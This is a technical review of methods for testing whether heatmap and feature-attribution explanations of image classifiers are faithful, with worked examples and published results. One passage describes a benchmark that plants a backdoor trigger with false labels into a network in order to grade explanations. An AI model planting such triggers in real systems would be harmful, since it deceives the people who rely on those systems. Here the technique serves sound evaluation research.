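Many evaluations compare a heatmap with where a person sees the object. In the pointing game, an image counts as a hit if the heatmap's brightest point lies on the object. Overlap metrics take the part of the heatmap above some threshold and divide the area it shares with a hand-drawn object mask by the area of their union.

In the example photograph, the bird fills the two upper cells of the feature map and the water fills the two lower ones. These are the scores of two heatmaps offered as explanations of the second network, with the threshold at half the maximum:

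| Heatmap | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Pointing game | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network's own map | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 2.25 | miss | 0 |
| Map taken from the original network | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | hit | 1 |

The faithful map gets the lowest possible scores and the false one gets the highest. A program that found the bird and coloured it in, without running the classifier, would also score perfectly. Even when the network does use the bird, a faithful map can score low on overlap, because the network may use only the beak, which covers a small part of the mask.

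*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the same objection, that the outline of a bird is not the correct answer for a heatmap because the model may also use the background. The paper instead tests heatmaps on circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded cartoon scenes from *Where's Waldo?*, and assumes that the network uses the shapes. This assumption is reasonable, but a network could still recognise a triangle by one corner and ignore the rest.

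Human ratings have a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Its developers presented it as an improvement because its maps are cleaner and easier to read, but it isn't clear that a correct map should be smooth.

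Some recent work still treats agreement with humans as part of faithfulness. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) proposes four criteria for faithfulness, one of which is agreement with correct attributions such as expert annotations. Its example is a photograph of a cat beside a litter box, where the annotations highlight the cat. If a network recognised cats by their litter boxes, a faithful heatmap would highlight the litter box and fail this criterion.

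Once other evidence has shown that an explanation is faithful, its overlap with the object shows whether the network uses the right part of the image. Without that evidence, a low overlap score could reflect a problem with either the network or the explanation. Chen and colleagues, who trained an explainer to split a CNN's logit, write that explanations which conflict with common sense usually reflect problems in the CNN's features. But if we credit the explainer for sensible explanations and blame the CNN for strange ones, no result can count against the explainer.

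### Agreement with a second method

Chen and colleagues also print Grad-CAM heatmaps next to their pie charts of part contributions, as evidence that the contributions are correct. But a heatmap has no separate value for each part, so it can't confirm that a bird's torso contributed 47.4 per cent. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient over its positions, and Chen and colleagues compute their prior weights in a similar way. The results of the two methods would therefore be somewhat alike even if the gradients described the CNN poorly.

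Two methods can agree and both be misleading. For the saturated unit min(1, *a* + *b*), gradient times activation and its equivalent LRP rule both assign zero contribution to the two filters. Agreement is better evidence when the methods are likely to make different errors, but such methods often disagree even on an ordinary prediction.

A benchmark can have the same weakness if its answer key comes from a procedure much like the method under test. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding a concept such as "smiling" in a photograph, hiding that region and recording the drop in the predicted probability. Its answer key also comes from hiding regions and recording the drop, but those regions are outlined in a dataset's annotations or by a segmentation model. TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in feature space,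 had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.32 with this answer key. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity could inflate their own method's score, and they ran another experiment to address this.

### FunnyBirds: a bird with removable parts

Another approach is to control the images and the training, so that the experimenter has independent evidence of what the network uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, and each of the 50 species is a unique combination of parts. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

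Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird without its beak. The drop in the species' logit then serves as the beak's true importance. A network trained only on complete birds might react unpredictably to a missing beak, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, they treated all of those species as correct during training. They also confirmed that a network did no better than random guessing on images with every part removed, so the background didn't reveal the species.

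To grade an explanation, they add up its attribution within each part and compare the ranking of the five parts with the ranking by logit drop. They publish the result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. Converted to ordinary rank correlations, with 1 for identical order and −1 for the reverse, the averages include:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
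| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The highest value among the 24 combinations of network and method was 0.58. The lowest was −0.52, for ProtoPNet, whose built-in explanations show similar patches from training images. BagNet, which scores small patches separately and adds up the scores, reached 0.52. That fits the idea that additive explanations work best for networks that are close to additive.

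The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. With integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, keeping only the parts marked as important preserved the prediction in 94 per cent of cases, and removing them changed it in 88 per cent. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either existing methods don't reliably convey how important each part is, or a single map is too simple a summary of the network.

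The answer key may also be part of the problem. The designers chose the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations, so about two-thirds of the species should have no neighbour that differs in only one part. Any four parts are enough to identify one of these species, so removing one part may hardly change the logit, as in the "either suffices" unit. Ranking the parts by these five small drops could then mostly reflect noise. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do.

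### Planting a shortcut

An experimenter can add an artefact to real photographs, instead of building images from scratch, and train a network on them so that it relies on the artefact. The main objection is that the network may not learn to do so. If a timestamp appears only on photographs of gulls, the network may still recognise gulls by their heads, in which case an explanation that assigns no contribution to the timestamp is correct.

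Zhou and colleagues (not the group behind class activation mapping) show that this undermines earlier benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known in advance. According to Zhou and colleagues, this benchmark expects high attribution for an object that goes with a particular background, although the network could classify the background without the object. They also retrained a network on another group's photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background matched the animal. The network could classify the animal alone, the background alone or both together, so it is wrong to count only attribution to the background as correct.

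Their remedy is to make the original content useless for predicting the label. For gulls and ducks, one would toss a coin to decide each photograph's label, then add a timestamp to every photograph labelled "gull". The birds then give no information about the label, so a network that ignores the timestamp has an expected accuracy of only 50% on new photographs prepared in the same way. More generally, if each original label is kept with probability *r* and flipped otherwise, the expected accuracy without the artefact is at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*.

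Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, each on two similar bird species and one artefact: blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching that accuracy by chance is below 1 in 10⁴³, so these networks must have used the artefact.

A correct explanation should place almost all its attribution in the region that the artefact can change, even in photographs without the artefact, because the network can classify a duck by the absence of a timestamp. None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there. The test tightly controls what the network uses, but it requires networks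 that have learned nothing about birds. A method might do better or worse on a network that combines a shortcut with real evidence.

### Watermarks that heatmaps highlight anyway

Clark and colleagues turned the horse-and-car case into a controlled experiment in 2026. They put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs, then trained CNNs to tell the animals apart. They trained a second group of CNNs with the watermark on half of each class, and a third group without it.

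The first group did use the watermark. Its AUC (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs in the test set. The second group scored 0.89 on both kinds of test set.

One study applied five pixel-level methods, including integrated gradients and two LRP rules, to the same test photographs with and without a watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received roughly twice the image's average importance, even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether it had been a clue to the class or equally common in both classes in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Simple edge detection, which doesn't use the network, gave similar maps.

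When Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code changed to 1 for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, the networks classified about equally well. But for the LRP ε-rule and a gradient-based version of SHAP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Both methods multiply by pixel values or by distances from a baseline, so brightness affects the result directly.

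Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to conspicuous image structure and very little to what the network learned. The evidence for the response to image structure is strong, but some of the maps may still be faithful. A network can process a watermark without treating it as evidence for a class, for example to subtract it from the fur underneath. The watermark also affected networks trained without watermarks, whose AUC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.85 on the set where dogs usually carried it. But someone looking for shortcuts needs to know whether a network used the watermark as evidence for a class, and these heatmaps barely distinguished the networks that did from those that didn't. The heatmap of the horse-and-car classifier was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

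### Checking that the network used the cue

High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier uses an artefact if the artefact is rare. *Which Modality Decides?* (August 2026), a benchmark for classifiers that take both images and text, puts a 3 × 3 pixel marker in the corner of 2 per cent of its digit images. In a medical dataset, a hospital marker goes with the label "abnormal" in 6 per cent of cases. A classifier could ignore either marker and lose little accuracy. The evaluation therefore keeps only inputs for which the classifier predicts the label linked to the marker even though the other evidence contradicts it. This confirms that the classifier used the marker on each of these inputs, but it selects the clearest cases. Explanations may be less reliable when the marker and the other evidence agree.

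In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) adapt the backdoor attack from security research. They retrain a network on images with a small trigger pattern and a false label until the trigger controls the prediction. To grade an explanation, they replace the pixels it ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the explanation correctly identifies the trigger, the trigger's pixels should be replaced first.

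*XAI-Units* (2025) takes the stricter position that planted answers are trustworthy only if the experimenter also builds the model by hand. Different trained networks can fit the same data equally well in different ways, so the data alone don't determine what a network uses. The original gull network is handmade, and its contributions are known because its three weights are. Such models are less realistic than trained ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its own fully synthetic tests may appear primitive next to real datasets and networks, and recommends them as a controlled trial before a method goes into use.

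### Randomising the weights

The weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a "sanity check", works without a planted answer. The experimenter replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, often layer by layer from the output downwards, and computes the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a version in which the network trains on random labels.

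Suppose we replace the original gull weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4 with −0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. The contributions given by weight times activation change from 3.0, 0.5 and 1.2 to −0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, so that method passes the test. A method that reports only the activations fails because it gives 2, 1 and 3 both times.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) introduces a CNN for recognising plant diseases and applies this test to its Grad-CAM maps. After the developers randomised the classifier's last layers, the maps became nearly uniform and no longer matched the leaf. The developers conclude that the original maps came from the learned weights and not simply from edges in the image. They are right to run deletion and insertion tests too, because passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the weights. For example, a method that swapped the head's and wing's contributions in the gull network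 would also pass.

Yang and colleagues object that randomisation changes the function being explained. If an explanation of the random network looks odd, we can't tell whether the method failed or correctly described a strange network. An explanation that changes little is also ambiguous. If most filters in a layer output zero for a photograph, a correct list of contributions measured from zero will contain mostly the same zeros before and after randomisation, so a high similarity score could count against a method that is right both times. The test is most informative when an explanation doesn't change at all.

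*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about written descriptions of a language model's internal state, argues that any check must be able to refute the explanation. Randomisation can refute a method that ignores the weights. The paper calls for testing a particular explanation by predicting what the model would do under an intervention, since that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

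### Does the explanation help anyone predict the network?

In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, participants see an input and its explanation and try to predict the model's output without access to the model. Researchers can then check these predictions against the model's actual output, instead of asking participants whether the explanation sounds right.

Participants who see the bias and every contribution in an additive explanation can add them up to get the logit, even if the individual terms are false. It is better to ask them to predict a change, such as how far the gull logit would fall without the water, because a false water term would then lead to a wrong answer. If the head is nonlinear, even correct contributions may not give the right answer, so a wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation was unfaithful.

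Studies with people are expensive and, as Hesse and colleagues note, open to human biases, so some researchers now use language models as judges instead. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour in 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why the model acted as it did or what it would do if something changed. An evaluator uses the explanation to predict the model's behaviour in unseen situations. The paper reports that its method, which verifies explanations, beats all the baselines on this measure. The result doesn't show that people would predict better with these explanations, which also aren't lists of feature contributions.

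The scoring has another limitation, which would also affect lists of contributions. The evaluator derives its test cases from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a broad pattern of behaviour. For the gull, "water raised the logit" is easier to get right than "water contributed 1.2". The paper therefore reports separately how informative each explanation is.

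Showing that an explanation helps people with a practical task is weaker evidence of faithfulness than showing that it helps them predict the network's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

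## Measuring contributions by removing features

Forward simulation needs participants, but a program can run a similar test without them. It removes a feature, runs the network again and compares the drop in the logit with the feature's reported contribution. Chen and colleagues trained an explainer to split a CNN's logit over object parts, and Zhang and colleagues built a decision tree for the same purpose. Both groups treat the effect of removing a part as its true contribution.

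### From a drop in the logit to a "true" contribution

The argument for this test has three premises:

1. A feature's true contribution is the change in the logit when we remove the feature.
2. If these changes don't sum to the logit, we can rescale them until they do.
3. The closer a list of contributions is to the rescaled changes, the more correct it is.

For a part *p*, Chen and colleagues set the activations of all its filters to zero and record the drop Δ*y*ₚ in the logit *y*. The true contribution is then

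*y* × Δ*y*ₚ / (sum of the drops for all parts)

In the linear gull example, removing the head lowers the logit by 3.0, removing the wing lowers it by 0.5, and removing the water lowers it by 1.2. These drops are the exact contributions. They sum to 4.7, but the logit is 3.7 because it includes a bias of −1.0. Rescaling them to sum to the logit gives 2.36, 0.39 and 0.94, so the formula gives the exact contributions a total error of 1.0. Chen and colleagues' explainer also has a constant term, so even a perfect explainer would show errors unless its constant was zero.

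In the unit max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, removing either filter lowers the output from 1 to 0. Rescaling these two drops of 1 to sum to the output gives 0.5 and 0.5, which are also the Shapley values. But removing a filter never lowers this output by 0.5, so the rescaled values no longer fit the premise that a feature's contribution is the drop caused by removing it. Testing against them would also count the integrated gradients split of 0.67 and 0.33 as wrong, though it too sums to the output.

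In min(1, *a* + *b*), with both activations at 1, both drops are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The formula can also inflate small drops. With a logit of 1, it would turn drops of 0.02 and −0.01 into contributions of 2 and −1.

The problem is harder to notice when a head contains both kinds of unit. Suppose the logit is

max(0, *a* + *b* − 2) + min(1, *u* + *v*)

with *a* = 2 and the other three activations at 1. The logit is 2, and the drops for *a*, *b*, *u* and *v* are 1, 1, 0 and 0. They already sum to the logit, so nothing looks wrong. Yet removing *u* and *v* together lowers the logit by 1, and the formula has in effect given their credit to *a* and *b*. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each of the four.

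The argument works for a head without interactions, where the drops need no rescaling once we subtract the bias. With weak interactions, it may be a fair approximation. As interactions get stronger, there is less reason to treat the rescaled drops as the true contributions.

### How the two methods scored

Chen and colleagues take the absolute difference between a part's reported and true contributions, average it over the images, and divide by the average absolute logit. They report this error for dogs. The prior is the loss that pulls the explainer's weights towards the CNN's own slopes, and β is its starting strength:

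| | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | **Average** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prior | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | **0.164** |
| With the prior, β = 10 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.092 | **0.100** |
| With the prior, β = 25 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | **0.089** |

Most of the improvement came from the eyes and from the mouth and nose. At β = 10, the setting used for the animal explainers, the torso and leg errors were slightly higher than without the prior. The stronger setting corrected this but gave slightly higher errors than β = 10 for the mouth, nose and ears.

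The average error of 0.089 is for only one of the five parts. The five errors add up to 44 per cent of the average logit, compared with 82 per cent without the prior. If the reported and true contributions have the same total, half of each figure is credit assigned to the wrong part, so the explainer with the prior misplaces about 22 per cent of the average logit. The comparison has no row for gradient times activation, so it doesn't show whether training an explainer improves on the gradients that guide it.

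Zhang and colleagues use the drop as the true contribution without rescaling it, which avoids dividing by zero. But with min(1, *a* + *b*), removing either filter changes nothing, so an explanation that assigns zero to both filters gets a perfect score.

Their errors for birds, as a share of the mean score, are lower at the finer levels of the tree, where fewer images share a set of weights:

| Level of the tree | Breast | Forehead | Nape | Tail | **Average** |
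|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.005 | **0.013** |
| 10th | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | **0.010** |
| 100th | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.005 | **0.009** |

The two groups define the true contribution differently and test different animals, and only the explainer's formula uses absolute errors, so their results don't show that the tree is ten times as accurate as the explainer.

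### Scores that are good by construction

Zhang and colleagues also compare the reported and true contributions of each filter. They measure fit by dividing the smaller value by the larger, so 0.5 and 0.9 give a fit of 0.56, and values with opposite signs give 0. For a VGG-16 trained on birds, the average fit rises from 0.21 at the second level to 0.37 at the hundredth. For an AlexNet, it rises from 0.47 to 0.66. At the leaves, where each training image has its own weights, the fit is 1.00 for every network.

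This score is perfect because the metric compares the leaf's numbers with themselves. The "true" values are the image's own slopes multiplied by its activations, not the effects of removing features, and a leaf uses those same slopes as its weights. The score is therefore not evidence that the explanation is correct. For max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), a leaf would report contributions of 2 and 1 and match the reference exactly, although the output is 1. At higher levels, the fit is useful because it measures how much detail the tree loses by giving many images the same weights.

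The explainer has a similar problem with its second metric, an entropy that estimates how much uncertainty about the true contributions remains once the explainer's are known. Lower is better. As the true contribution of concept *i*, Chen and colleagues use

*y*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ × |α| / |*w*|

where *y*ᵢ is the concept's value, α is the list of the explainer's weights and *w* is the list of prior weights. But training pulled α towards *w*. An explainer that copied the ratios of the prior weights would have no error at all on this metric, whether or not those ratios were right.

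As expected, adding the prior improved the entropy in every case, lowering it from −1.35 to −2.39 for AlexNet, from −1.96 to −4.79 for VGG-16, and from 1.65 to 0.48 on average for the face attributes. These results confirm that the prior influenced the explainer. The dog results are better evidence of correctness because they come from running the CNN with parts removed.

### Removing one filter at a time

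Even a test that runs the CNN can give some methods an advantage. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with removal on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and switched them off one at a time, by setting a filter's bias to minus infinity so that its ReLU always outputs zero. They then correlated the conductances with the drops in the logit, and repeated the procedure for three other scores:

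| Score | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues say the test artificially favours gradient times activation. Removing one filter while all the others stay on is much like measuring the gradient at the photograph, whereas conductance adds up gradients along the whole path from a black image to the photograph.

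That description is fair, but whether "artificially" applies depends on the question. Gradient times activation was the better predictor of what happens when a single filter is switched off. This result doesn't carry over to other questions, such as how the network built up its score from the baseline. The correlations are also not strictly comparable, because the ten filters were selected separately for each method and the spread of their drops affects the correlation.

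Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed several filters together. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters changed the predicted class, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. This test can detect backup filters that single removals miss, but Dhamdhere and colleagues report no corresponding figure for gradient times activation, conductance's closest competitor.

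### Infidelity: checking many removals

Instead of choosing between single and joint removals, we can ask how well the contributions predict the results of many different changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this idea into a metric called infidelity. An explanation gives each feature a weight φᵢ. The tester subtracts a random amount *I*ᵢ from each feature, compares the predicted drop with the actual one, and averages the squared difference:

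infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢ*I*ᵢ − [ *g*(*z*) − *g*(*z* − *I*) ] )²

With a zero baseline, removing a feature subtracts its whole activation, so its contribution is φᵢ*I*ᵢ. When we remove a group of features, the predicted drop in the output is the sum of their contributions.

The weights with the lowest infidelity have an exact formula. For a fixed set of perturbations, the metric is a sum of squares in φ, so this is a least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

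φ* = (average of *II*ᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of *I* × [ *g*(*z*) − *g*(*z* − *I*) ])

where *II*ᵀ is the table of products *I*ᵢ*I*ⱼ. This is a linear regression, without a constant, of the drop in the logit on the perturbation. COAR, the component model of Shah and colleagues, uses a similar regression.

The best explanation therefore depends on which perturbations the tester chooses. These are the infidelities of five splits of max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), where every possible removal lowers the output by 1:

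| Contributions of *a* and *b* | One filter at a time | Both together | All three removals equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients: 0.67, 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times activation: 2, 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.67 |
| Least squares for the last column: 0.67, 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removal exactly predicts the effect of removing either filter alone, while the Shapley value and integrated gradients exactly predict the effect of removing both. If all three removals are equally likely, the least-squares split has the smallest squared error, even though its contributions add up to 1.33 instead of 1. For min(1, *a* + *b*), weighting the three removals equally gives contributions of 0.33 and 0.33, which add up to 0.67 instead of 1.

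Yeh and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. If the tester removes features one at a time, the optimal contribution of each feature is the drop in the prediction when it is removed. If the tester instead changes one feature at a time by a very small amount, the optimum is the gradient. If the only perturbation moves every feature to its baseline, any complete split is optimal. A particular distribution over groups of features gives the Shapley value. Because each of these rules is optimal for some choice of perturbations, infidelity can't determine which rule is correct in general. It measures how far a rule is from the best possible additive split for the chosen perturbations.

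In a linear head, the lowest achievable infidelity is zero for any mixture of removals. In the example it is 0.11, so no pair of contributions can predict all three removals. The five dog parts in Chen and colleagues' test have only 32 combinations, counting the intact dog. Running the CNN's head on all of them would show how well the best additive split could do, without rescaling anything.

Some versions of the metric don't test the overall scale of the contributions. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) multiplies the whole map by a fitted factor before comparing it with the actual drops. This makes sense for heatmaps with arbitrary units, but a split of the logit should also get the scale right. With the fitted factor, contributions of 6.0, 1.0 and 2.4 for the gull would score as well as the true 3.0, 0.5 and 1.2.

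### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common removal tests for heatmaps use only the order of the features. The deletion curve records the network's score as we remove features from the most important to the least. A small area under the curve is good, because removing important features should lower the score quickly. The insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the most important features first, so a large area is good.

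The previous section's two imperfect explanations of the gull logit gave head, wing and water contributions of 2.5, 0.9 and 1.3 (explanation A) and 3.0, 0.9 and 0.8 (explanation B). Removing features in A's order takes the logit from 3.7 to 0.7, −0.5 and −1.0, an average of −0.27. B's order gives 0.7, 0.2 and −1.0, an average of −0.03. A lower average is better, so A scores better on deletion. But B has the lower infidelity on single removals, at 0.11 compared with 0.14. The two metrics rank the explanations differently even on a linear head, where the true contributions are known.

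Any list with the same order as A gets the same curve. That includes (300, 1, 2) and (−1, −3, −2), which has every sign wrong. Deletion and insertion can therefore support a claim that the head mattered more than the water, but not a claim that the head contributed 3.0.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) studies when a single ranking of features can give the best set of every size. It can if the best set of *n* + 1 features always contains the best set of *n*. Additive heads have this property, but interactions can break it. In a head that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 2) + 0.3*u*, with *u* = 1, the best single feature is *u*, which gives 0.3, while the best pair is *a* and *b*, which gives 1. The best pair does not include *u*, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

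They also show how to estimate the area without computing the whole curve. If the curve's values lie between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 185 randomly chosen points are enough to get within 0.1 of the true area with 95 per cent probability, however many pixels the image has.

This makes it practical to train an explainer directly on the metric. Ra-NEM, a method from Møller and colleagues, trains a second network to produce a map for each image. At each step, it keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels and adjusts the map so that the original network's output stays close to its output on the full image. Møller and colleagues report that the maps score higher on faithfulness than those of other methods, do well on stability, and pass a weight-randomisation test.

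The high insertion and deletion scores show that the training worked, much as the entropy scores did for Chen and colleagues. But this training target is computed from the network's response to removal, so the maps contain real information about the network. The other tests are more independent but weaker, since a map that never changes, for example, would get a perfect stability score.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) also learns a ranking. It reports deletion and insertion scores averaged over three replacements for missing pixels: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image. It also reports two other faithfulness metrics and a comparison with outlines of the object, to show that the gains don't just reflect the training objective. The comparison with outlines tests plausibility, so it can't rule out that the method has learned to exploit removal metrics.

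### Images unlike any photograph

Covering a gull's head with a black patch removes the head from the photograph but also adds a patch. The logit may fall because the head is missing or because the image is unlike those the network was trained on. Setting filters to zero can cause the same problem, because the resulting combination of activations may be one that no photograph produces.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 replacements for the deleted features, including constant colours, noise, shuffled patches and images with some frequencies removed. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could choose one that made a favoured method look good.

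The insertion ranking, based on 14,000 explanations, was much more stable, but it may still be wrong. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. For deletion, 80 per cent came from images closer to normal photographs. The insertion curve starts from an image that contains only the replacement, so a high score may mainly reflect how quickly a method restores something recognisable.

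Picard and colleagues prove that the best method can change with the replacement even when the model is linear, so unnatural images are not the only cause of such changes. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method based on random masks, rank features best when removal sets them to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank them best when removal adds uniform noise.

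In the gull example, setting a filter to zero changes the logit by the filter's weight times its activation, which is 3.0 for the head, 1.2 for the water and 0.5 for the wing. Adding noise between 0 and 1 raises each activation by 0.5 on average, whatever its value, so the average change in the logit depends only on the weight. That change is 0.75 for the head, 0.25 for the wing and 0.20 for the water, which puts the wing above the water.

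A good replacement should remove information and still leave an image that the network can process normally. None of the existing replacements did both, and most of them made the network confidently predict some class even when they filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off but didn't eliminate it. If the final layer is linear, such an image would also be a concrete example of the all-zero baseline, since the logit would equal the bias. But pasting a patch of it over a gull's head doesn't guarantee that only the head filter's activation falls to zero.

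### Removing and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train new networks on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The method replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images. It then trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation.

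An experiment with randomly chosen pixels shows the reason for retraining the network after removing pixels. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each were replaced. Networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, not from missing information.

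Hooker and colleagues also tested a linear model on artificial data with 4 useful features out of 16. They used the worst possible ranking, which put all 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

On three photo datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient estimate, but two variants, one that squared the estimates and one that took their variance, did much better than random. These results concern pixel rankings, not the sizes of contributions from filters or parts.

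Retraining also means that the test no longer uses the network that the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This inference can fail for the second gull network, which relies on water. Removing the birds' heads from every photograph could make it harder for a new network to recognise gulls, even though the original did not use them. If we correctly identify the water and remove it, the new network can learn to use heads and lose little accuracy, in which case the correct explanation would score worse than the wrong one.

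Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the related problem of redundancy, where accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed. They test several levels of removal to look for a sudden drop.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all its information about the network. For example, images might have two pixels, each randomly black or white, with the colour of the first as the label. If each map marks the pixel its network relies on, removing the marked pixel leaves the label visible whenever the network relies on the second pixel. If every map marks the first pixel instead, removing it always hides the label, so the ROAR score is better, although the map is now the same for every network.

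In real images, the shape of the removed area affects how much accuracy is lost. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with an accuracy of 0.71, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 0.28. Neither choice uses information about the network, but scattered pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours. Yeh and colleagues give the same reason for using square patches to measure infidelity.

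Blurring a map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. Song and colleagues tested this in 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of map, three datasets and three levels of removal. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small, and the comparisons aren't independent. But blurring can't add information about the network, so a better score on these benchmarks doesn't by itself show that a map is more faithful.

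### When metrics disagree

Metrics can still disagree when each works as intended. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares infidelity with two tests for explanations that select a few important features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the selected features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other features, and should be small. The paper proves that any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

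The head max(0, *a* + *b* − 2) + min(1, *u* + *v*) gives a simple example, with the logit as the score. Suppose one explanation selects only *a* and another selects only *u*:

| Selected feature | Logit without it | Comprehensiveness | Logit with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *u* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Selecting *a* is better on comprehensiveness, and selecting *u* is better on sufficiency. Both results are correct. Removing *a* eliminates half of the logit, but *a* does nothing alone. Keeping only *u* produces the other half, but removing *u* leaves that half intact because *u* has a backup.

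Earlier studies had documented such conflicts in practice. Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to heatmap metrics and found that the metrics don't measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues object to responding by looking for the most reliable metric, because a metric can reliably measure the wrong thing.

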